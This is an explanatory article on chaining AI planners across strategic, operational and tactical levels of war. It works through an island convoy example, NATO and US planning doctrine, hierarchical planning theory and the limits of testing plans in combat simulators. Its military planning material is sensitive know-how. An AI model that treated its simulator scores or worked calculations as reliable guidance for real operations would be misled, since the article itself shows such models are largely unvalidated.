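# Linked AI planning at the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war, with plans tested in simulation

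## Levels of war, military planning and simulation

In linked AI planning, several AI systems make military plans at different levels of command and pass them from one level to the next. In the full version, one model proposes a campaign plan, a simulator computes how it might turn out, and the model revises the plan based on the results. Other systems then turn the final version into tasks for ships, aircraft or troops. The idea follows how military headquarters already divide their work. Its vocabulary comes mostly from doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces publish on how they plan and fight.

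### The three levels

At the strategic level, a state or an alliance sets its war aims and decides what it will commit to reach them. At the operational level, a theatre command (the headquarters responsible for a whole region) arranges campaigns that serve those aims. The main product of this level is the campaign plan, which arranges several operations in time and space to reach a strategic aim. At the tactical level, units carry out individual engagements and tasks.

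NATO has headquarters for each level. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, directs the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE). SHAPE plans at the military-strategic level and assigns tasks to joint force commands, which plan at the operational level. Component headquarters below them write the tactical plans. The tactical level therefore ranges from a headquarters that commands a fleet to a lieutenant with a few tanks.

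Headquarters also send plans up the chain of command. A component headquarters submits its course of action (COA) to the operational commander for approval. A COA is one candidate way to carry out a mission and states who does what, where, when and with which resources. The operational commander combines the approved tactical plans into one operational plan. SHAPE then reviews that plan and merges it into the strategic plan.

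The levels of war are not sharply separated. American doctrine also has a "theater-strategic" level that overlaps with the others, according to NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

Time spans differ considerably between levels. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (National Research Council, 1998), a study of how to represent soldiers' decisions in military simulations, describes planning in the US Army. Small units plan and act within minutes or hours, and much of their planning concerns the route to an objective. From company to brigade, the harder problem is coordinating several units. At division level and above, an operation may take days and its planning weeks or months, and supply matters more.

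When headquarters plan one after another, the higher ones can use up the time that the lower ones need. NATO therefore advises each headquarters to spend no more than a third of the available time reaching its commander's decision. With 27 days available, the strategic headquarters may take 9, the operational headquarters 6 of the remaining 18, and the tactical headquarters 4 of the remaining 12. That leaves 8 days for units to prepare. Headquarters can save time by planning in parallel, though the lower ones then work from drafts that may still change.

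### An example: five convoys to an island

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose an enemy fleet blockades an island that needs 6,000 tonnes of supplies within 20 days. Five convoys are available, each carrying 1,500 tonnes. Four would deliver exactly what the island needs, but three would deliver only 4,500 tonnes, so the plan can absorb the loss of one convoy but not two.

The strategic level decides that the island must hold out, adopts the target of 6,000 tonnes in 20 days, and releases the convoys and a number of escorts. It also sets limits, which might include a ban on attacking ports in the enemy's home territory, for fear of a wider war.

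At the operational level, the theatre commander decides when each convoy sails, which route it takes, how to divide the escorts among the convoys, and what to do if one fails to get through.

Officers at sea make the tactical decisions. They choose speed and formation, and decide when to turn away from a suspected submarine and when to fire.

The theatre commander cannot foresee everything those officers will meet. Commanders therefore include in their orders a short statement of intent, which gives the purpose and the desired end state. Subordinates follow it when the detailed plan no longer fits. Here it might be "At least four convoys in port by day 20." A convoy commander who has lost radio contact and finds the planned route mined can infer from this that a two-day detour may be acceptable and a return to base probably is not.

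### From mission to orders

Headquarters at all levels plan in much the same steps. The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process, which Kuczynski (2023) describes in *Military Decision-Making Process* as a systematic way for commanders and their staffs to apply doctrine and critical thinking to a problem. An older US Army field manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, divides the work into seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several COAs, examines how each might play out and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the orders. The US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a publication on large-scale combat operations, describes the process as still the main one for division staffs. NATO's sequence also has seven steps and differs only in detail.

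The process begins when a headquarters receives a mission from above. The staff checks how much time it has and warns subordinate units that orders are coming.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires. The National Research Council describes a plan much as a computer scientist would, with an initial state, a goal state, and constraints on the actions that may lead from one to the other. The enemy, the terrain and the available troops belong to the initial state, while the mission and the time allowed define the goal. Where facts are missing, planners make assumptions, for instance that the island's port will stay usable. NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and planners may not assume a critical problem away. Each assumption also counts as a possible risk, and the staff needs an alternative plan in case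 it proves false.

COA development starts with the enemy. Intelligence officers describe at least the enemy's most likely COA and its most dangerous one, and planners then draft their own. For the island, one COA might send all five convoys together under a heavy escort. Another might send them singly, some days apart and by different routes, and another might attack the blockading fleet before any convoy sails. NATO planners put each draft through five tests:

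- Feasibility: do time, space and resources allow it?
- Acceptability: are the likely gains worth the casualties and other costs?
- Completeness and compliance: does it answer who, what, when, where and why, and does it follow doctrine?
- Exclusivity: does it differ enough from the other COAs to make a comparison worthwhile?
- Suitability: does it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance?

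A draft plan with only three convoys fails on suitability, however safe it is. The staff must fix or drop it before the commander sees it.

In COA analysis, the staff plays each surviving option against the enemy's options, usually as a wargame. In the Army practice that the National Research Council describes, the game runs in short cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, a convoy takes the northern route, enemy submarines move to meet it, and patrol aircraft shift north in response. The staff records the timing of every unit's actions in a table called a synchronisation matrix. Ideally, the staff plays each COA against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy COA, so three COAs require six games.

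According to NATO, wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate a COA" (course of action), and planners should treat them as signs of risk and opportunity.

The staff then compares the COAs against criteria the commander has chosen, such as speed or expected losses, and recommends one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or send the staff back to develop a new one. Once the commander approves a COA, the staff writes the orders, which state the COA, the commander's intent and a mission for each subordinate headquarters. In NATO, the higher commander must also approve the outline plan before the staff can finish the detailed version.

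Planning continues during execution. Staffs compare events with the plan and change it when the gap grows too wide or an opportunity appears, which is called replanning. Good plans include options for some of these changes in advance. A "branch" covers a contingency within the current phase, such as the loss of the second convoy, and a "sequel" covers what comes next. The National Research Council found in 1998 that Army doctrine seemed to cover monitoring and replanning less well than planning before an operation.

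In practice, staffs often depart from this process, according to the researcher Fallesen's review of hundreds of studies and reports, which the same study cites. Many staffs skipped the wargame or played it superficially. They tended to pursue one idea until it failed before looking for another, and when they produced three COAs, these were sometimes "the best", "the look-alike" and "the throw-away". More than thirty years after Fallesen's review, *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired major who taught the process, still describes staffs habitually producing one directed COA "with two throwaways". Fallesen did not think the habit was always bad, since experienced officers may recognise a workable answer quickly. But these departures matter for any comparison between AI and human planners, because the human baseline could be either the process in the manual or the one staffs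 follow, and the two can differ a lot.

### Simulators and wargames

A simulator is a program that computes how a situation develops from a starting point. In its simplest form it applies one rule over and over:

next state = f(current state, own actions, enemy actions, chance)

The state lists everything the program tracks, including the position, cargo and fuel of each convoy and the positions of enemy submarines. The function f contains the rules for updating the state, such as how far a ship sails in an hour, at what distance sonar detects a submarine, and what damage a torpedo does. The program uses random numbers to represent chance, so a torpedo that hits in one run may miss in the next. The enemy's actions can come from a fixed script, from a program that reacts to events, or from a person.

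Chance affects each run, so a planner can learn little from just one. Analysts run the same plan many times and count how often it succeeds. If success means that at least four convoys arrive by day 20, and this happens in 700 runs out of 1,000, the plan has a 70 per cent success rate in the simulator, though its chances at sea may differ.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to their consequences, in a setting where failure is safe. An expert's judgement, agreement among the players, a fixed set of rules or a computer model can determine those consequences. A human umpire can still enforce the rules, although the Naval Postgraduate School observes that many people now assume software does this. A wargame may therefore include a simulator, but simulators can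 also run on their own.

Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* argues that a very good model of how a ball moves when forces act on it reveals very little about soccer. Such a model leaves out opponents who are trying to win. Human players can provide that opposition, but they are slow and never play the same game twice. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. A simulator can repeat a run exactly, given the same inputs and random numbers, and can work through thousands of variations in the time a human team takes to discuss its first move.

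The handbook classifies an activity as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis, not a wargame, if an automated system makes the decisions. AI researchers use the word "wargame" more loosely. For example, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) refers to "automated wargaming platforms". The looser sense, in which people or programs may play the sides, is the practical one for AI planning.

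### The full chain

An AI planning chain joins these pieces. The planner is often a language model, which is an AI model trained on text. It can write plans, orders and inputs for a simulator. The planner receives the strategic aim and drafts a campaign plan. A simulator runs the draft against a simulated enemy and returns a score, perhaps tonnes delivered and ships lost. The planner then revises the draft and the simulator runs it again, until the score is good enough or time runs out. This cycle is called the simulation loop, and it takes place before anyone executes the plan.

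The next stage is refinement, which turns a plan made at one level into a more detailed plan at the level below. Military organisations have long worked this way. According to the National Research Council, the tasks in one unit's plan become the missions of its subordinates. In linked AI planning, the subordinates may include agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and often call other software. An agent might plot a convoy's course and adjust it as reports of submarines arrive. Lower levels can have their own simulation loops, with finer detail and a shorter horizon. There may be approval points between the stages, where a named person must accept, change or reject an output before the chain continues.

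Aims, tasks, resources and limits flow down the chain. Judgements of feasibility, reports of losses and news of progress flow back up. For the convoys, the traffic might look like this:

| Link | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and operational | Land 6,000 tonnes in 20 days; use these five convoys and their escorts; leave the enemy's home ports alone | Whether four arrivals look feasible; expected and actual losses; tonnes landed so far |
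| Operational and tactical | Sail on a set day by the northern route; use the assigned escorts; stay inside the patrolled corridor | Whether the route and timing are feasible; ships lost or damaged; position and expected arrival |

The information passed upward mixes simulated results with reports of real events. Before the convoys sail, the planner can undo a simulated loss by changing the draft plan. Once they are at sea, any ships lost are real, and the planner can only replan with what is left.

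The complete chain is a reference design for seeing where a given system fits, and most real systems have only parts of it. One may generate courses of action but have no simulator to test them. Another may have both a planner and a simulator but rely on people to pass the results to the units. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, describe existing planning systems as fragmented and confined to particular domains. They propose an architecture that runs from the first intelligence analysis to evaluation after the mission, with different wargaming models for different sizes of unit, but others would still have to build it. They also note that most technical details and test results of end-to-end systems are secret, so a more complete chain could exist without outsiders knowing.

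## Theory of joining plans across levels

A plan can be sound at one level of command and impossible to carry out at the level below. A theatre commander may choose sensible routes, dates and cargoes for five convoys, and the plan can still fail because the escorts for the fourth are refuelling on the day it should sail. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions, have studied this problem since the 1970s. They worked mostly on puzzles, robots and logistics, so their results apply to war only by analogy. They established when a high-level plan can always be refined into a detailed one, and how much computation refinement takes when it may fail.

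### Task networks

The closest formal counterpart to a staff turning a mission into orders is the hierarchical task network (HTN), which *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) credits to Erol and colleagues (1994). Some tasks in the network are primitive: a unit or machine can carry them out directly, and an "operator" states their preconditions and effects. Compound tasks need breaking down first, and a "method" gives one way to do it. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a method as a pair:

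m = (c, tn)

Here c is the compound task, and tn is the network of subtasks that may replace it, along with constraints such as their order.

For the island, "bring convoy 3 to port" could be a compound task with two methods. One is to load the cargo, assign two escorts, sail the northern route in formation and unload. The other is to put the cargo on fast ships that sail alone at night. The planner picks a compound task, replaces it with the subtasks of a method that applies, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. According to *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026), a successful plan is a sequence of executable actions that satisfies all the constraints.

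Planning from approved methods suits armed forces, since much of their doctrine consists of such methods. But the planner cannot find even a good plan if no method allows it. A method that looks applicable at the higher level can also fail lower down, for example if it needs two escorts and the staff finds that fewer than two are free.

### Abstraction and the downward refinement property

Another approach is to solve a simplified problem first. ABSTRIPS, a planner from the 1970s, ignored some preconditions at the higher level and restored them later. A convoy planner might choose sailing dates without considering escorts, then add the steps needed to provide them.

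Planning an outline first and then filling in the details can greatly reduce the search. Suppose a plan needs nine steps, with ten choices at each. A direct search may have to consider 10⁹ sequences. If the planner can first find a three-step outline (10³ sequences) and then fill each of three gaps with three steps (another 3 × 10³), it considers only 4,000. Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, the search can shrink from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

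One of those assumptions is the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang defined in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without returning to choose another. A weaker guarantee is that every detailed solution corresponds to some abstract one. A workable campaign plan is then among the candidates, but the planner may pick an unworkable one first. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that the stronger property is rare in actual planning problems.

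If the higher level describes the lower one accurately enough, planners can refine each high-level action separately without having to undo earlier choices. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves this for what logicians call a sound abstraction. For the convoys, this would mean that any escort schedule the staff picks for convoy 1 leaves a workable one for convoy 2, and likewise for each later convoy.

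Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1994), analysed how much search a planner needs when a hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property. Let p be the probability that a planner can refine a given plan to the next level, and B the number of candidate refinements. If p = 1, the hierarchy reduces search by the full amount. If p is below 1/B, most plans fail early, so little work is wasted. Between these values, the planner searches the most, because many plans are dead ends that it may have to refine a long way before finding out. The amount of search grows by a factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ, where n is the number of levels. B is usually large, so most imperfect hierarchies fall in this range.

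To put a number on p, suppose each of the five convoys has a 0.9 chance, independently, of a workable escort schedule. The chance that all five have one is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

About two plans in five must therefore return to the level above, even though each part looks fairly safe. With ten candidate refinements per plan, pB is 5.9, so each extra level multiplies the search by about six. For the whole plan to have a 0.9 chance of success, each convoy would need a chance of about 0.98.

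Slack helps a great deal, because the island needs only four convoys and the chance that at least four have a workable schedule is 0.92. But a plan with only four leaves no reserve, so losing one convoy would leave the island with fewer than it needs.

Bacchus and Yang also found that hierarchies usually work better when the chance of successfully refining a plan rises towards the lower levels, because fewer plans then fail after most of the work is done. A military planner therefore has reason to check the scarcest resources first. If a shortage of escorts is the most likely obstacle, the theatre headquarters should deal with it before anyone plots a course.

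### Shared fuel, time and weapons

The calculation above treats the convoys as independent, which they rarely are in war. Suppose there are six escorts and each convoy needs two. The passage takes four days each way, and escorts then need two days to refuel, so a pair that leaves on day 1 is ready again on day 11. The theatre plan has convoys sailing on days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. There are enough escorts for any one convoy on its own, but the first three take all six and leave none for days 7 and 9. The tactical staff cannot solve this by rescheduling the escorts, so the theatre headquarters has to move the last two convoys to days 11 and 13, which still gets them to the island by day 17.

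Weapons cause the same difficulty, because torpedoes fired by one convoy's escorts are not available to the next. Delays also spread, because a late return makes the next departure late. The enemy can also attack whichever refinement the staff chooses, but Bacchus and Yang's model has no opponent.

Abstraction also reduces planning work much less when plans share resources. If five convoys each have ten possible schedules and do not affect each other, the staff has 50 schedules to check. If the convoys all draw on the same escorts, the staff may have to check as many as 100,000 combinations.

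Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025), in *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, studied a close parallel in which a simulated robot had to pack slabs and blocks into a box and close the lid. The high-level description left out the box's limited volume, so the obvious plan was to put everything on the floor of the box, even though a single slab fills that floor. Recent language models can make similar mistakes. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra picked sensible subgoals for robots but often failed to foresee how one action would restrict the next.

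A partial remedy is to give the higher level a summary of what the lower one might need. In *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information*, Clement and Durfee attach to each abstract task the conditions that must apply, and those that may apply, once a planner refines the task. Suppose five convoys each need between 300 and 450 tonnes of escort fuel, depending on their routes, for a total of 1,500 to 2,250. With 1,400 tonnes in stock, the theatre planner can reject the plan at once. With 2,300, there is enough fuel whichever routes the convoys take. With 2,000, the answer depends on the routes, so the planner has to ask the level below. Tech Briefs describes a scheduling program, written for NASA at Caltech, that also summarises the resource needs of abstract activities, for several agents with shared resources.

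### Options and coordination

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has its own way to connect levels. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced "options" in 1999. An option is an action that lasts many steps. It consists of the states in which it may start, a policy for choosing the smaller actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. "Escort convoy 3 to the meeting point" might start once two escorts have full tanks, and stop on arrival, after 72 hours or when an escort is lost. The higher-level agent chooses between options and leaves the steering to the policy. It values an option o that starts in state s and lasts k steps as:

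Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here E is the average over chance outcomes, the r terms are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. V(s′) is the value of the state in which the option ends. If the higher level's description of s′ leaves out how much shared fuel remains, V(s′) can be the same for an option that empties the tanks as for one that saves half the fuel.

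Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, apply this idea to military units, using trained agents that pass subgoals and stopping conditions down to the next level. They caution that the best solution within a hierarchy may not be the best solution to the original problem. For example, if every convoy option includes its own escorts, the agent will never discover that two convoys could sail together and share escorts.

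Control theorists looked more directly at how a higher level should divide resources among the units below it. In *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel, Systems* (1970), Mesarović, Macko and Takahara analysed a coordinator above several units that each solve their own problem. The coordinator can predict how the units will affect each other, for instance how much fuel each will leave for the rest, and correct the prediction until it matches their plans. Or it can change the units' incentives, for example by putting a price on fuel. If five convoy planners request 2,250 tonnes and only 2,000 are available, the coordinator raises the price and asks again, without needing to see their detailed schedules. Pricing works best for resources that divide smoothly. Escort ships can only be assigned whole, so there may be no price at which requests for them match supply.

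### Three forms of coupling

A designer who connects planners at two levels has to decide what passes between them and how often. The main choices differ in cost:

| Coupling | Computation | Delay | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders flow down only | One plan at each level | None before execution, but failures appear during it | High, even when the plan is bad |
| Failures return upward | Another plan at both levels after each failure | One more round for each failure | Good once a plan passes, but planners can repeat a mistake |
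| All levels replan continuously | Planning never stops | Shortest response to events | Lower levels may never settle |

Sending orders down makes sense only when the lower level can nearly always find a way to carry them out. In a field trial with several robots, *Real-World Deployment of a Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Multiagent Planning System* (2024) found that robust planners at each level could absorb small errors in the plan above, such as a waypoint in a bush beside the road. Commander's intent similarly helps human subordinates work around small errors in their orders. Neither robust planners nor commander's intent can make up for missing forces, such as two escorts that a plan requires but that do not exist.

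If failures are reported to the level above, the convoy planners can estimate the delay. Suppose each round of planning takes 12 hours and each new plan has the same 0.59 chance of being workable. They will need 1.7 rounds on average, or about 20 hours, and there is a 7 per cent chance that they still have no workable plan after 36 hours. A good failure report should improve the odds for the next attempt by telling the theatre planner why the last one failed. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the report includes the planner's error comments, the step at which it failed, and a sentence naming the action and the cause, such as a collision or an object out of reach. For the convoy, that sentence might be "Convoy 4 cannot sail on day 7, because all six escorts are at sea or refuelling until day 11."

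Yan and colleagues' robot experiments suggest how much this feedback matters. In their system, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) wrote constraints in advance and revised them after failures. It solved all 30 packing problems. Without the revisions, it failed on several of the larger packing problems and on every problem with three or more ingredients in a harder cooking task. An older method that also learned from failures solved none of the six-item packing problems, which the researchers attribute partly to its cumbersome way of recording constraints. So the upper planner also needs an efficient way to use the feedback it receives.

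Continuous replanning is attractive when events move fast and plans are easy to change. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) uses it for a robot that pushes objects. The planner adjusts the costs it assigns to later subgoals whenever a push turns out to be infeasible, and it does not need an accurate physical model.

A fleet is much harder to redirect. If a convoy staff needs ten hours to write an escort schedule and a new theatre plan arrives every six, the staff never finishes one. With a new plan every 24 hours, it has 14 hours left to brief crews and move fuel. AI could cut the ten hours to minutes, but ships would still need days to reach their stations. Because of late reports, the planner may also send escorts north to fix a shortage that no longer exists, then send them south again when the next report arrives. To prevent this, a designer can freeze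 the first few days of the plan, or allow a change only if the expected gain outweighs the disruption of switching.

### What wargame designers found

People who run wargames have struggled with the same trade-offs. The US Naval War College once used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators to connect the levels in its Global War Games. When it could no longer spare so many, it asked CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, for a better method. In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, Perla and Markowitz (2009) relied on professional judgement, drawn from their own experience and interviews with game designers across the US armed forces. They did not test the methods against each other.

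Some games play the strategic level first and pass its guidance down. This saves senior officers' time, but they have often left by the time the lower players need the guidance changed, so controllers answer for them. Other games play the tactical level first and record the results in a table, which umpires consult during the strategic game. This is fast, but it restricts the senior players' choices, and umpires must improvise when those players do something the table does not cover.

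In what Perla and Markowitz call a melded game, players at all levels play at once, and the main problem is time. Tactical players may decide in seconds, while strategic players may take weeks of game time. If each day of war takes an hour to play, three strategic decisions 30 days apart require 90 hours. Plans at different levels can also become inconsistent. In one of their examples, a theatre staff plans with two aircraft carrier groups while the national leadership is still deciding whether to take one away. If the decision arrives late, controllers must either judge the battle with one carrier group, which annoys the players, or cancel the orders and wait for new ones.

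Skipping ahead in a game can leave units following outdated orders. In one large computer-driven game, players ended the day by ordering their aircraft to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight the controllers advanced the game by several weeks, and the enemy army changed direction, but the aircraft kept bombing the empty positions. The players had given a clear order, but they had not told the controllers what to do if the enemy moved.

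*Conversations with Wargamers* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009) describes an attempt by US Joint Forces Command to connect a simulation of large formations to a more detailed one. The programmers had to translate the senior player's intent into commands that the simulated units could follow. This took years, and human decision-makers helped work out realistic responses. Sue Numrich of the Institute for Defense Analyses thought it would have been better to put a human commander between the two simulations. Language models now make the translation much easier, since they can read a statement of intent written in plain language.

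Matthew Caffrey, a wargamer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, called the mismatch in decision speeds a "way the world works" problem and said it had no technical solution as long as people played at several levels. He wanted AI to replace the lower-level commanders. US Army wargamers had told him a few years earlier that this looked feasible up to company level. They were less hopeful about battalions and larger units, where supply, engineering and coordination between units start to matter.

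## Theory of testing a plan in simulation

The enemy may defeat a campaign plan even if every subordinate headquarters can carry it out. The simulator's score is meant to show that risk, but it can mislead if the planner ran the simulator too few times or picked the luckiest of several results, or if the simulator does not match the war. More runs reduce the effect of luck but do not correct errors in the simulator.

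### What a success rate measures

The 70 per cent success rate in the earlier convoy example is an estimate of how often the plan would succeed over endless runs in that simulator, with its particular ships, weather and enemy. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the estimate and that long-run rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. For 700 successes in 1,000 runs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the long-run rate probably lies between 67 and 73 per cent. With the same success rate in 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6 points and the range widens to 61 to 79 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

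Comparisons between plans are less certain still. If two plans each succeed in about 50 per cent of 100 runs, the difference between them has a standard error of 7 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. A planner can reduce this error by testing both plans with the same random numbers, so that both face the same storms. Then only the runs in which one plan succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If 10 of the 100 runs are like this, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

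None of these ranges allows for mistakes in the simulator. If it makes submarines slower than they really are, a million runs will give a precise but wrong answer. Users may not notice the error. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, people can argue with a human umpire's ruling but often accept a model's without question.

### Picking the plan with the best score

A simulation loop that tests many drafts and keeps the one that scores highest introduces another error, because the winning score tends to overstate the plan's true success rate. Suppose ten plans each have a true success rate of 50 per cent in the simulator, and the planner runs each of them 100 times. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The winner therefore scores about 58 per cent, although it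 is no better than the other nine.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every single estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high. The size of the error depends on how many plans compete and how often the planner runs each one:

| Equally good plans, true rate 50% | Average best score, 100 runs each | Average best score, 1,000 runs each |
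|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 16 | 58.8% | 52.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

The disappointment is smaller when the plans really differ in quality, because a clearly better plan is usually chosen on its merits. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed the smaller disappointment in a correction to their figures.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each score towards what the planner would have expected before the test. Suppose that similar plans have averaged 50 per cent, and that their true rates typically differ from that average by 5 points. The standard error of a score from 100 runs is also 5 points, so the planner should move the estimate only halfway from the average to the score. A plan that scored 58 per cent therefore gets an estimate of 54. This works well if there is a record of similar plans, but there may not be one in a new war.

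It is simpler to run the winning plan again with new random numbers and ignore its old score. In the example, the new score will average 50 per cent.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the same effect outside the military. Language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on questions kept out of the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Checking the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the error on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

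A planner that tests every draft in the same 16 storms can go wrong in the same way. New storms are easy to generate, since the simulator only needs new random numbers. They make the score unbiased, but they do not improve the plan itself. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new questions for every round, and the final result did not improve. Most rewrites after the first had made things worse.

### Verification and validation

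Fresh runs do not remove bias in the simulator. To find it, analysts have to compare the simulator with its design and with the real world. The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires both checks for models that support its decisions. DoD (2024) defines verification as determining whether a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. An official may then accredit the model, which means certifying it for that use.

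A programmer can verify that the sonar in a convoy simulator detects submarines at the distance set in the design. To validate the simulator, analysts must find out at what distance real sonar detects submarines in the waters being simulated, because a program can match its design even if the design distance is wrong.

DoD's weapons-testing manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), prescribes a cycle of "predict, live test, refine". Analysts use the model to predict the result of a live test, run the test and then improve the model. They may accredit the model only for the conditions in which they have validated it. An automated planner can easily produce plans that fall outside those conditions. For example, a simulator validated for slow convoys in the open ocean will also score a fast dash through shallow water,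 and the score will not show that the simulator has not been validated for it.

This kind of validation is practical for narrow engineering models. *A Two-Phased Approach to Model Validation* (Born, 1994) describes a project that covered problems such as detecting and tracking a target. The project first checked the model's components against technical intelligence, then the whole model against flight data.

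Campaign models offer no such opportunity. Large wars are rare, and nobody can rerun one with a different decision. Surprise, morale and the quality of command affect the result but are hard to measure, and the next enemy may have new weapons. Even data on single weapons are poor. A RAND dissertation on the simulations that DoD uses when buying weapons found no current data source that adequately represents how weapon systems behave in combat.

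### The "base of sand"

Davis and Blumenthal, who built combat models themselves, wrote the best-known critique of them, *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), for the research organisation RAND. They examined models of conventional forces from battalion to theatre level and argued that the US Department of Defense was too enthusiastic about faster computers and better networks and paid too little attention to whether the models were right.

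Little money went into collecting data on combat. Organisations sometimes accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. Many models calculated losses in detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes buried in the data. Officers who played theatre-level games "learned" that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. The simulated Soviet army advanced at a pace Western officers found plausible, although Soviet doctrine called for a faster one. An AI planner that revised its plans in such a simulator would learn the same lessons, and it would have no knowledge of military history to check them against unless its designers supplied it.

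The models also gave conflicting results. When policymakers asked in early 1989 how far NATO could cut its forces and still cover its front, the answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The analysts did not at first mention the inconsistency.

Davis and Blumenthal doubted whether "validation" was the right word, since it suggests more certainty than a combat model can offer. They preferred "evaluation" and wanted people to use models to explore possibilities, not to produce answers. Others had made similar complaints before them, including GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which had described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "relatively primitive".

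Critics say little has changed. Lawrence (2018), of the Dupuy Institute, wrote that nobody had ever validated JICM, a theatre-level model. The institute's *Combat Adjudication* (2019) reported that its author knew of no major validation effort in 25 years except the institute's own. The institute has a competing model, and an outsider may not know of classified work. The institute also notes that three other analysts published a partial rebuttal of its critique in 2018.

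The institute tested its model on battles from the First World War onwards. By its account, analysts ran each battle with equally effective troops on both sides, used the result to work out how effective the troops must have been, and ran it again with that figure. Planners don't have that figure before a battle. Davis and Blumenthal likewise found that combat models in general are sometimes more useful for describing past battles than for predicting new ones.

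Recent official assessments mostly concern weapons and single engagements, where validation should be easiest. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, states that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, so testers need simulations that they continuously check against physical tests. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the US develops validated, detailed models. Recent tests of shipboard electronic warfare had only two validated threat models available. The office has also lost staff. An audit found gaps in its expertise in fields such as electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

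Davis and Blumenthal also complained that no one was in charge of combat modelling nationally. In a 2025 study for the US Space Force, *More Effective and Efficient Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, Nacouzi, Yonekura and colleagues still had to recommend that the service put a single organisation in charge of planning how it uses models.

### How model errors accumulate

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still be far off at the end. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculated how far. Suppose that, in every situation, the simulator assigns at most 0.01 of the probability to the wrong next state. After one step, the simulated and real probabilities overlap by at least 0.99. Each further step preserves at least 99 per cent of the remaining overlap, so after 30 steps it is at least:

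0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The two can differ in the probability of any outcome, including success, by at most the remaining 0.26, so the simulated success rate may be up to 26 percentage points too high or too low.

A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose a convoy's passage takes 30 steps, and at each step the convoy has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a mine and being lost. If the simulator leaves out the mines and nothing else can go wrong, the plan succeeds every time in simulation and 74 per cent of the time at sea. Most errors do less damage, since some cancel out and others have no effect on whether the plan succeeds. But an error of at most 0.01 in every situation is a very demanding standard for a combat model.

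Textbooks such as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) break the total error down into errors at each step. Adding 0.01 for each of 30 steps gives 30 percentage points, which is close to Lobel and Parr's figure. For 200 steps, the sum is an impossible 200 points, while their formula gives 87.

Smaller time steps alone do not solve the problem. A 20-day operation has 480 hourly steps, and the error at each step must stay below about 0.0006 to keep the worst case at 26 points.

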